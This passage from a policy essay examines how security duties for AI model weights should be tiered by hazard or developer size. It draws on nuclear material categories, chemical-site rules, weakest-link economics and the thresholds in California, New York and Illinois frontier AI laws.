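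The duty to protect a model that could help make a biological weapon should end only when a public model gives comparable help with that task. Somebody would have to test both models to find out. A law should not set the end date by adding the average time open-weight models take to catch up to the protected model's release date. Open-weight models might catch up in programming long before they catch up in biology, particularly if their developers leave dangerous biological data out of the training.

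The danger may remain after the duty ends. An Epoch AI report dated 29 October 2026 describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download that model, so guarding another model with the same ability would not keep the ability from attackers. Defenders would do better to spend their money on delivering fixes faster.

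Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, gives a more general reason to expect the value of a theft to fall. Once a developer has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so theft saves them less money. But falling costs also give more people a reason to acquire the capability, so the danger to the public can grow even as guarding any one copy becomes less useful.

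Measuring hazard against public models would lighten the duties of many small holders without exempting small firms. A thirty-person company that runs a model a year behind the frontier would probably have a light duty, because comparable open-weight models would already exist. A frontier developer would usually train its next hazardous model before the duty for the last one lapsed, so it would need strong security all the time. The rule would be most awkward for a small licensee with a frontier model, which might need SL3 protection for only six months. That is too short to justify building its own defences, so renting space from a well-protected host would make more sense.

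The definition also lets a developer end its duty by publishing the weights, because a stolen copy would then give a thief nothing that wasn't already public. Publishing would be the cheapest way to comply, so a hazard-based security rule needs a separate rule about when a developer may release a hazardous model. The European exemption for some open-weight models raises a related problem.

### Nuclear material by type and mass

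The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) has set duties by hazard for decades. It sorts plutonium and uranium into three categories by type and mass, and states must apply the matching protection during international transport, including any storage along the way. The limits below are for material that has not become highly radioactive in a reactor. "Highly enriched" means that at least 20 percent of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

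| Category | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium (mass of uranium-235) | Protection in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | Category II protection, plus access only for people of established trustworthiness and guards in close contact with response forces |
| II | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, inside a barrier with few, controlled entrances |
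| III | More than 15 g, up to 500 g | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg | An area with controlled access |

Shipments by road or sea in all three categories require advance arrangements between the sender, receiver and carrier. Category I shipments also require escorts who watch them constantly and can quickly contact response forces. Below the Category III limits, the convention recommends only prudent management.

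The category depends on the type of material as well as its mass. Three kilograms of plutonium are in Category I, but the same mass of uranium-235 is in Category II if the uranium is highly enriched and in Category III if the enrichment is between 10 and 20 percent. The owner's size makes no difference, so a university shipping three kilograms of plutonium would have to arrange the same protection as a national power company.

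Nuclear material that is hard to steal can drop to a lower category. A state may move used reactor fuel down one category while its radiation exceeds 100 rads an hour at one metre, because anyone who tried to carry it off would quickly receive a dangerous dose. A similar allowance might suit model weights that work only inside a protective device of the kind *AI Security Priorities* describes. The model would be just as dangerous, but a stolen copy would be harder to use.

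The convention also bars a state from allowing an export until it has received assurances that the material will have the required protection throughout the journey. A rule for weights could borrow this condition by requiring a developer to confirm that a licensee meets the security level for a model before sending it the weights. A 2005 amendment extended the convention's protection duties beyond shipments to domestic facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021) records the change as in force from 8 May 2016.

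### Chemical sites and the explosion at West, Texas

The US government used a similar approach for chemical plants under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which it created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. As the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program* explains, any site with more than a set quantity of one of about 300 listed chemicals had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's security agency, CISA, then decided whether the site was high-risk.

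CISA placed each high-risk site in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 for the most dangerous. Each site then had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, and expectations were stricter for the more dangerous tiers. Mitch and colleagues report that a firm unable to use one measure could propose another that achieved the same result. This gave small sites some flexibility in how they met the standards. About 3,300 high-risk sites were in the programme when it ended, according to Chemistry World.

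The programme's reliance on self-reporting failed in the small town of West, Texas. On 17 April 2013, a fire at a local fertiliser company set off its stock of ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The company had told a Texas state agency that it stored about 270 tons of the chemical, but it had never filed the report CFATS required, so federal chemical security officials had not assessed the site. The case shows that a small business can hold enough dangerous material to devastate its neighbours, and that a hazard-based rule can miss such a business if the rule relies on self-reporting. It is not evidence about the programme's effect on theft, because nothing was stolen, and a CFATS plan might not have prevented the fire.

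An exemption for small firms would have legally excluded the fertiliser company, so the West case does not support tiering duties by size. The better remedy is for the regulator to get the information from another source. This should be easier for licensed AI models than for fertiliser, because the developer knows whom it has supplied. A regulator could require the developer to report every organisation that receives the weights, so it would not have to rely on each licensee knowing the rule. The regulator would still miss a small developer that trained a hazardous model and told no one.

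CFATS's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023 because Congress did not renew it in time. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, the agency can no longer require sites to report their chemicals, carry out their security plans or admit its inspectors. Companies also lost the programme's system for vetting new staff.

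Supporters have tried to bring the programme back, including through an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to 3E, which covers chemical regulation. But the administration's proposed budget for 2026 removed the programme's $40 million and 178 posts on the ground that it had expired, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment FY 2026 CISA Budget* (2026). CISA still offers voluntary help to chemical sites.

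The expiry is weak evidence of whether tiering by hazard worked, because the programme had wide support in both parties and in the industry. A more relevant weakness is that the programme's cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without a review or update, as Mitch and colleagues note, and some sites found it no longer applied to them. Model abilities change much faster than the properties of chlorine, so a regulator that left its tiers for AI models unchanged for a decade would soon be protecting the wrong models.

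### One copy is the whole hazard

The comparison with nuclear material fails because a thief needs only one copy of a model. To get two kilograms of plutonium from sites that each hold 400 grams, a thief has to rob five of them, and the authorities have a chance to stop him after each theft. A site with 400 grams can therefore reasonably have weaker protection than one with two kilograms. A thief who steals one copy of a model can make as many more as he likes, so he gains as much from a holder with one copy as from a holder with a thousand, although the second has more places to guard.

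The nearest equivalent to a small mass of plutonium is part of a weight file. Half a file is generally of little use to a thief, which is why rate limits can help. But an organisation that uses a model needs all of its weights, so it cannot reduce its duty by holding less, as a laboratory with plutonium can. The Small Quantities Protocol lightens nuclear safeguards for states with small holdings because smaller quantities are less dangerous, but model weights have no such relation between quantity and danger.

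Stolen weights are also harder to recover. The convention requires states to cooperate to find and return stolen nuclear material, which makes sense because a thief who returns it no longer has it. A laboratory can also discover a theft by checking how much plutonium it has. Neither measure helps with weights, because the thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. Preventing theft therefore matters even more for weights than for plutonium.

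Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a site cannot wait for its stock to become harmless, but a model can lose most of its value to a thief within a year as open-weight models improve. A rule for weights could sort models by type, much as the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material sorts nuclear material, but it would need to replace the convention's mass limits with regular comparisons with models anyone can download.

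## The objection that the weakest holder sets everyone's security

If a thief needs only one copy of a model, its careful holders can do little to make up for a careless one. A thief who cannot break into the developer's data centre can try to steal the same file from a licensee's office. This leads to a third view, that no holder of model weights should have lighter duties, whether because it is small or because its model seems less dangerous. On this view, thieves can also use a published lighter tier to choose their first targets.

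### The lowest point in the wall

The argument comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group regardless of who contributes. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of such a good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities, in which the smallest or the largest contribution determines the amount. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied all three rules to computer security and illustrated them with a walled city.

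| Rule | Protection from efforts x₁ to xₙ | The walled city |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, whose strength depends on everyone's total work |
| Weakest link | The smallest x | One wall of uneven height, which attackers cross at its lowest point |
| Best shot | The largest x | Several walls, of which only the highest matters |

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions come closer to the ideal under the weakest-link rule than when they are added together. Nobody can leave the work to a neighbour, because the neighbour's extra effort cannot make up for anyone else's shortfall. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly supported this prediction. This weakens the case for a compulsory uniform duty, since it suggests that holders might protect their weights without one.

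However, the result depends on the members having similar benefits and costs. In Varian's model, each member i chooses an effort xᵢ to maximise vᵢP(min(x₁, x₂)) − cᵢxᵢ, where P is the chance that the system stays secure, vᵢ is the value member i places on that, and cᵢ is the member's cost per unit of effort. Identical members can reach the ideal level of effort voluntarily, but if members differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone.

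Suppose a theft from either firm in the earlier example would cost the large one $500 million and the small one $60 million, its whole value. Suppose also that a unit of effort costs each firm $10 million a year and that P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). The large firm would want to spend until the yearly chance of theft fell to 10/500, or 2 percent, while the small firm would stop at 10/60, about 17 percent. Since only the lower effort counts, the large firm has no reason to spend more than the small one. The best level for the two firms together would be 20/560, about 3.6 percent, and counting an additional $1 billion of harm to the public would lower it to about 1.3 percent.

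Varian's answer is a common standard of care. He showed that simply making firms pay for the harm they cause does not generally produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. A court or regulator has to set a level of effort, and a firm that falls below it must pay the other firm's losses if the system fails. The ideal effort is the same for both firms in his two-firm model, which is the closest thing to a formal argument for uniform duties.

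### From dikes and power grids to model weights

Pure weakest-link cases are uncommon. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, preferred a milder "weaker-link" version, in which the smallest contribution has the greatest effect but larger ones still help. They gave protection against computer viruses on a network as an example. In their numerical illustration, a second unit of effort from one member adds less than a first unit from the other.

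Nuclear policy does not fit a single type. Arce and Sandler classed promoting non-proliferation as "better-shot", where the largest efforts matter most, while AI Impacts (2016) listed it as a matter of mutual restraint. Both described efforts to stop states from acquiring weapons. Guarding existing weapons against theft is closer to the weakest-link case, because a thief can go to whichever country guards them worst. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage notes that countries with better controls help others secure their stockpiles, since almost nobody benefits from loose weapons.

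The objection is less developed for AI. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, examined whether the idea of a public good helps with the dangers of advanced AI, drawing on nuclear safety and other fields. Brundage points out that attackers need to succeed only once and have many possible ways in, but he is describing one company's problem. Mitch and colleagues discuss weak links in the power grid and the payment card system. On AI, they worry that one laboratory's negligence could damage trust in the whole industry, and that firms may neglect security if they think their rivals do.

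The power grid is an example of a real weak-link problem that led to regulation. In 1965, a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then set up voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. After the grid's largest blackout, in 2003, Congress passed a law in 2005 that made compliance compulsory. AI weights differ from the grid because a badly run utility can cut off its neighbours' power, while a theft of weights from a small licensee does not affect the large developer's servers, though it makes the developer's precautions much less useful to the public.

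### The chance that at least one copy gets out

Suppose holder i has a chance pᵢ of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that no copy is stolen is the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all holders, written ∏(1 − pᵢ). The chance of at least one theft is therefore 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

Sella Nevo, who led the study behind the SL1 to SL5 scale, applied the same arithmetic to one company's staff in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 percent sure of each, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98^50, a little over a third. He doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people.

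The figures below apply the formula to holders of equally hazardous models. The yearly chances are invented.

| Holders | Calculation | At least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong holders at 1% | 1 − 0.99³ | 3.0% |
| The same three, plus five lightly protected holders at 10% | 1 − 0.99³ × 0.90⁵ | 42.7% |
| As above, with the strong three cut to 0.1% | 1 − 0.999³ × 0.90⁵ | 41.1% |
| All eight at 1% | 1 − 0.99⁸ | 7.7% |
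| Seven at 1% and one at 10% | 1 − 0.99⁷ × 0.90 | 16.1% |

A tenfold improvement by the three strong holders lowers the total risk by less than two percentage points, while bringing the five weak holders up to the common standard lowers it by 35 points, to 7.7 percent. If one of the five doesn't improve, the risk is 16.1 percent, about twice as high.

Even so, this is barely a weaker-link case. Removing one percentage point of risk from a weak holder lowers the total by 0.64 points, compared with 0.58 for a strong holder. The weak holders matter mainly because they have much more risk to remove, and removing it probably costs less per point. The table also shows that extra copies add risk even when their holders protect them well. Three strong holders have a combined risk of 3.0 percent, and eight have 7.7 percent, so a regulator worried only about theft would prefer fewer copies to better-guarded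 ones.

Weak holders can also discourage strong ones from investing in security. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled situations in which each member's risk depends on what the others do, and found that everyone may invest too little because each expects the rest to. Suppose one of the three strong holders would lose $500 million if a copy leaked from any holder. If the only other holders are strong, cutting its own risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent saves it about $4.4 million a year on average. With the five weak holders present, the saving falls to about $2.6 million because a copy is more likely to leak from another holder anyway. If the improvement costs $3.5 million a year, the firm will make it only if the weak holders are absent. Heal and Kunreuther also found that a small group can sometimes tip everyone else into investing, which suggests a regulator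 might not have to compel every holder.

### Thieves who choose and suppliers that holders share

The formula treats each holder's risk as fixed, but thieves can pick their targets. Suppose eight groups each make one serious attempt a year, with a 1 percent chance of success against a strong holder and 10 percent against a weak one. If each group attacks a different holder, the total chance of a theft is 42.7 percent, as before. If all eight choose weak holders, it rises to 1 − 0.90⁸, or 57.0 percent, and further improvements by the strong holders make no difference. Even a single weak holder would produce the 57 percent, as in Hirshleifer's pure weakest-link rule, if every group found it and the attempts remained independent.

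Varian's model gives a reason to expect thieves to behave this way. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to spend all it can. Suppose a thief values the AI model at $100 million and pays $10 million per unit of effort, a ratio of 0.1. He would leave the large firm alone, since its ratio is 0.02, and keep attacking the small firm, whose ratio is 0.17.

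Real thieves would not always target the weakest holder, because they would need to know which organisations hold copies, and a licensing deal may be secret. Repeated attempts on one firm are also not independent, because a failed attempt may alert it. If light duties mean SL1 and full duties mean SL3, a lighter tier mostly helps professional hackers and criminal syndicates, who could steal from a holder at SL1 but not from one at SL3. The most capable states might succeed against both. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that a company's level of security matters even when it cannot keep out the best state operations, and the same is true of a licensee's.

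Shared suppliers can raise or lower the chance of at least one theft. If the chances in the table already include the risk from a common supplier, thefts will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one will be lower than 42.7 percent. It could be as low as 10 percent if the five weak holders always lose their copies together and any theft from a strong holder happens at the same time, though every incident would then involve at least five holders. It could be as high as 53 percent, the sum of the individual chances, if no two thefts ever happen in the same year.

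A shared supplier can make every holder less safe. Suppose all eight holders meet the common standard but use the same software, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone corrupts it and steals the weights. The total annual risk of theft rises from 7.7 to 12.3 percent, and the holders can't bring it below 5 percent by spending more on their own defences.

Nevo described a real attack of this kind. Starting in 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence put a backdoor into updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers picked more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and several US government departments, for closer attention. The hackers had undetected access for about 14 months. Nevo also warned that software for training AI models relies on a great many outside components, and that some of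 this software is documented as not meant for secure environments.

### Which exemptions the objection defeats

The arithmetic is a strong argument against exempting small firms from a duty that applies to larger firms with equally hazardous models. It also counts against exempting universities, government agencies or non-profit evaluators that hold the same weights. Any of these holders may deserve financial help, but weaker protection at one of them raises the risk for everybody.

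The objection does not show that a holder of a harmless model needs the same protection. The formula multiplies the chances only for holders whose copies would let a thief do the harm in question. Stealing a photo-sharpening model would not make a biological attack any easier, so the firm that holds it is not included. Brundage similarly wants very rigorous security for some AI systems but thinks it would be a mistake to lock down every system.

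The objection returns if inaccurate tests lead the regulator to put hazardous models in the light-duty tier. Suppose the regulator considers the five lightly protected holders' models harmless, but each classification has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. With a 10 percent chance of theft, each of these holders then has a 1 percent chance of losing a hazardous model in a given year. Including the three strong holders, the chance of at least one such loss is 7.7 percent, the same as for eight well-protected holders of models known to be hazardous.

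A correct classification can also become wrong. Brundage expected GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to become much more capable once the company applied reinforcement learning to it at scale. Someone with a stolen copy might make similar improvements, using techniques that nobody had when the regulator assessed the model. A model can therefore need better protection as it ages. Nevo also argued that a stolen model still matters after its developer has a better one, because the thief can still use it to do something terrible. That concern is weaker where an equally capable open-weight model exists.

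Suppliers are a harder problem because they may not hold any weights. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor, which shows that a company with advanced security can be vulnerable through its contractors. Neither a size threshold nor a duty limited to companies that hold weights would necessarily cover that contractor.

The law could make the holder responsible for every route to its weights, and apply security duties directly to the few suppliers whose access could let someone copy the weights. Extending full duties to every supplier would be a poor solution, since a large AI company may have thousands, including caterers and payroll firms. It would be cheaper for the holder to limit what each supplier can reach. Brundage observes that almost nobody who uses a model, even among a company's own researchers, needs direct access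 to the weights.

### What a uniform duty costs

A uniform high duty can cost more than the harm it prevents. In the table, bringing the five weak holders up to the common standard lowers the yearly chance of a theft by 35 percentage points. If this costs each of them $10 million a year, or $50 million in all, the benefit exceeds the cost only when a theft would do more than about $143 million of harm. The expected benefit is $350 million a year for a model whose theft would do $1 billion of harm, but only $350,000 a year for one whose theft would do $1 million.

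Brundage thinks the main drawback of strong security is the delay to research and products, rather than the money spent. Work slows, for example, because fewer employees can work directly with a model. He argues that a company could not accept a measure that cut its pace by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that security against states would slow safety research a lot, along with work on capabilities. A uniform rule would impose that delay even on researchers whose models pose no danger.

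Such a rule must also set one level of security for everyone. *AI Security Priorities* describes protecting weights from the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security, so a rule that required it would put every holder in breach. Under pressure from small firms, a legislature might choose a level they could all reach, which would leave the most hazardous models with too little protection. Something like this may have happened with the power grid. Mitch and colleagues report that the industry body's standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices recommended by a leading standards organisation.

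Some holders would not comply. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly burdensome rules can lead to resistance or superficial compliance. In the early years of the US health privacy law, regulators relied on self-assessment and later found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards. Suppose a moderate duty that all five weak holders can afford would cut each one's yearly chance of theft from 10 to 5 percent. The yearly chance of at least one theft across these five and the three strong holders would then be 24.9 percent. Under the full duty, it would be 7.7 percent if everybody complied, 23.7 percent if two of the five did not, and 30.7 percent if three did not. On these figures, the full duty is better if at least three of the five comply.

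The full duty compares much less favourably with the moderate duty when thieves can choose their targets. If eight groups of thieves all attack the weakest holders they can find, the moderate duty leaves a 33.7 percent chance of a theft. The full duty leaves a 57.0 percent chance if the thieves identify even one holder where each attack still has a 10 percent chance of success. An advocate of strict uniform duties therefore needs some way to take the weights from a holder that doesn't comply. Checking licensees before they receive the weights would help, but not with a small firm that trained the model itself.

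A uniform duty would also spread scarce inspectors more thinly. A regulator with 24 inspector-months a year could spend eight months on each of three holders, or three months on each of eight. If the rule also covered 42 firms with harmless models, each of the 50 would get about two weeks. Regulators can concentrate on the worst cases, as the US nuclear regulator does when it sends inspectors to sites with repeated or serious incidents, but for model weights the first serious incident may be the theft that inspections were meant to prevent.

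### One standard for every card merchant

The payment card industry has a compromise between uniform duties and lighter tiers. After widespread fraud, it wrote a common standard for merchants, banks and payment processors, because one careless business could expose other people's card details. Its 12 requirements cover matters such as network access and testing. A corner shop that takes cards has to protect the data, just as a national retailer does. Mitch and colleagues note that a business may use a different measure if it can show that the measure achieves the same security objective.

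The card companies require different proof of compliance depending on how many transactions a merchant handles in a year. The largest merchants need a formal yearly assessment, while small ones can generally fill in a questionnaire about their own security. This saves small merchants money and leaves assessors free for the businesses that hold the most data, without lowering the standard for anyone.

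When researchers tested the tools used to scan merchants' networks for weaknesses, some failed to detect known flaws consistently, according to Mitch and colleagues. As a result, businesses with serious unresolved problems sometimes received certificates. Self-assessment is an even weaker check, so a lighter standard of proof can result in weaker protection.

Transaction volume makes sense as a measure for cards because a thief who breaks into a shop with 2,000 customers gets far fewer card numbers than one who breaks into a chain with 20 million. Banks can also cancel and replace stolen cards. A thief who steals a hazardous model from a small holder gets the whole model, and nobody can cancel it. A rule for weights that borrowed the card industry's approach should therefore require stronger proof of security for more hazardous models. A thirty-person licensee with a model that could help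 make a biological weapon would need an outside assessment, while a large firm with a photo-sharpening model could fill in the questionnaire.

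## Which developers the revenue and compute thresholds catch and miss

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that deal with weight security at frontier developers. All three require a developer to publish a plan for protecting its weights only if it is above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Requiring both avoids the less serious mistake in the earlier example, because a large firm with a photo-sharpening model does not have to publish a plan. It makes the more dangerous mistake more likely, because a developer with a hazardous model is exempt if it earns too little revenue or used too little compute to train the model.

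### California's two thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first of the three. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation. Its main definitions build on one another:

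- A **foundation model** learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks.
- A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer added later.
- A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

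A developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so the law can apply before there is a finished model to steal. All revenue counts toward the revenue threshold, not just revenue from AI, so Google's advertising revenue alone would put Google DeepMind over it. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer or the two are under common control, so a start-up doesn't cross the threshold merely because a large company buys a minority stake.

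### A plan to follow, with no minimum level

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The developer must describe its approach to this topic, but the law doesn't specify a security level, class of attacker or list of controls. A company that described SL2 measures and followed them would comply, even if its model warranted SL4.

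The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A company that promises to keep out foreign intelligence services therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises sensible precautions. This rewards vague wording, which was already common in the companies' voluntary policies. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith. It also lets developers black out passages to protect their cybersecurity, so the public may see little of what a framework says about weights.

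The word "unreleased" in SB 53 may create a loophole. If customers can use a model only over the internet, its developer has not released the weights, and the legislature probably meant to include such weights. But the law also requires developers to publish each model's "release date", the date the product becomes available. Because SB 53 does not define "unreleased", a developer could argue that the weights of a model already on sale count as released.

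The reporting rules are weaker still on theft. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the weights in March and nobody was hurt until November, this provision would not require the developer to tell the state before November. By then the authorities would have lost months in which to trace the thief and warn other holders. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed in July, covered any unauthorised access to the weights or removal of them, even if nobody was hurt.

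### What smaller frontier developers must do

A developer with a frontier model but no more than $500 million in revenue has few duties. When it makes a new model available, it must publish a report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. None of these concerns security. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

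The state has little power to enforce even these duties against a smaller developer. Its civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, as does New York's. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but a small firm that never published its report would face no fine under the clause. The lighter tier in these laws imposes almost no duty to secure model weights.

### From $100 million to $500 million

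SB 53 originally had no revenue threshold. The July 2025 draft applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The committee then added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

By 11 September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, apparently as a political concession. In its analysis for that day's hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not estimate what compliance would cost a firm at either threshold, or identify the developers that the higher one would exempt.

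Some of the opponents had asked for nearly the reverse. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a powerful model, and quoted the warning from California's own expert group against developer-level thresholds. Their argument is a good one, although they had an interest in making it because they represent many large technology companies, which a size threshold singles out. Anthropic, which supported the bill, took the other side and wrote that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models".

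The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings: models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need another law. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the committee expected that the department could propose criteria based on capability. However, the department must keep the "large" category for "well-resourced" developers, and only the legislature can change the law.

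### The vetoed bill and the laws that followed

SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, began much closer to hazard-based tiering. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, defined a "hazardous capability" as one that would make certain harms significantly easier to cause, including mass casualties from a weapon and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The bill also covered any model that its developer expected to perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations would have in 2024.

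Zvi's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes how the amendment that added the $100 million cost condition also deleted the clause covering models with performance similar to that of a hypothetical 2024 model. Because that clause depended on what a model could do, it would have continued to cover capable models as training became cheaper, without needing an update. But a developer and a regulator could have disagreed about how well the hypothetical model would have performed.

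The vetoed bill went further than SB 53 on security. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place before they began training. According to the National Law Review, they would also have had to report a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The governor objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and exempts more developers from its main duties. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so an exemption from it gives up less protection.

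New York's law changed similarly. As the legislature first passed it, the RAISE Act applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on computing, according to A&O Shearman. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. A laboratory that spent $300 million of its investors' money on computing and sold nothing would count as a large developer only under the first version.

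The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions. It requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The exemption does little harm while universities lack the computing power to train frontier models, but it depends on the type of institution, regardless of what models a university might hold.

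Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first of these laws to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the penalties and dates in the three states.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
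|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Money threshold for the main duties | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Weight security | Protections before training | Published plan | Published plan | Published plan, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
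| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In effect | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The audit is the most important addition for weight security. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read the passages that the developer has blacked out for the public. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and report material departures from the law's requirements. To prevent leaks, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and copy nothing. But the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own plan, so a company with a modest plan could pass every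 year.

### Federal law and the White House Accord

Federal law could override all three statutes. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York acted soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. Pozza, Scott and White describe the New York law as in tension with his administration's efforts. Illinois still enacted its own law the following summer. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so an act of Congress is the greater threat to these laws.

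The states let a developer satisfy their rules on incident reports by following a federal standard they have approved as equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that in Illinois, the standard must also require outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force and no revenue or compute threshold. It covers only the companies that signed it, so a seventh company with an equally hazardous model would have no obligation under it unless it joined.

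### The thresholds applied to real developers

Anthropic built leading models before it earned much money. When it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, its revenue for the previous calendar year was far below $500 million, so it would not have counted as a large developer under the revenue threshold. Its executives have publicly put its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) at roughly $100 million at the start of 2024 and $1 billion at the start of 2025.

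It is less clear whether Anthropic would have counted as a large developer when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If its annualized revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $100 million to $1 billion during 2024, its total revenue that year was about $390 million. That would have put it above the $100 million threshold in the July draft but below the $500 million threshold that became law. Faster growth early in the year could have put it above both.

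Anthropic also first switched on its ASL-3 protections for this model, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The law might therefore have placed Anthropic in the lighter tier just when the company had decided it needed stronger security. The effect would have been small, since Anthropic had already published a safety policy and was following it voluntarily. But a less careful company with the same revenue would not have been required to publish a policy or follow one.

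OpenAI would have had the same status when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It had started selling ChatGPT subscriptions only the month before, and its 2022 revenue was a small fraction of $500 million. Both companies now earn many times the threshold. This suggests that a revenue test catches established leaders but tends to miss the next company to catch up with them, because a start-up can train a leading model a year or two before its sales reach the threshold.

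Because the revenue threshold uses the previous year's figure, a developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 1 January 2028. It might hold a frontier model throughout 2027 while having to meet only the short report requirement and the other light duties.

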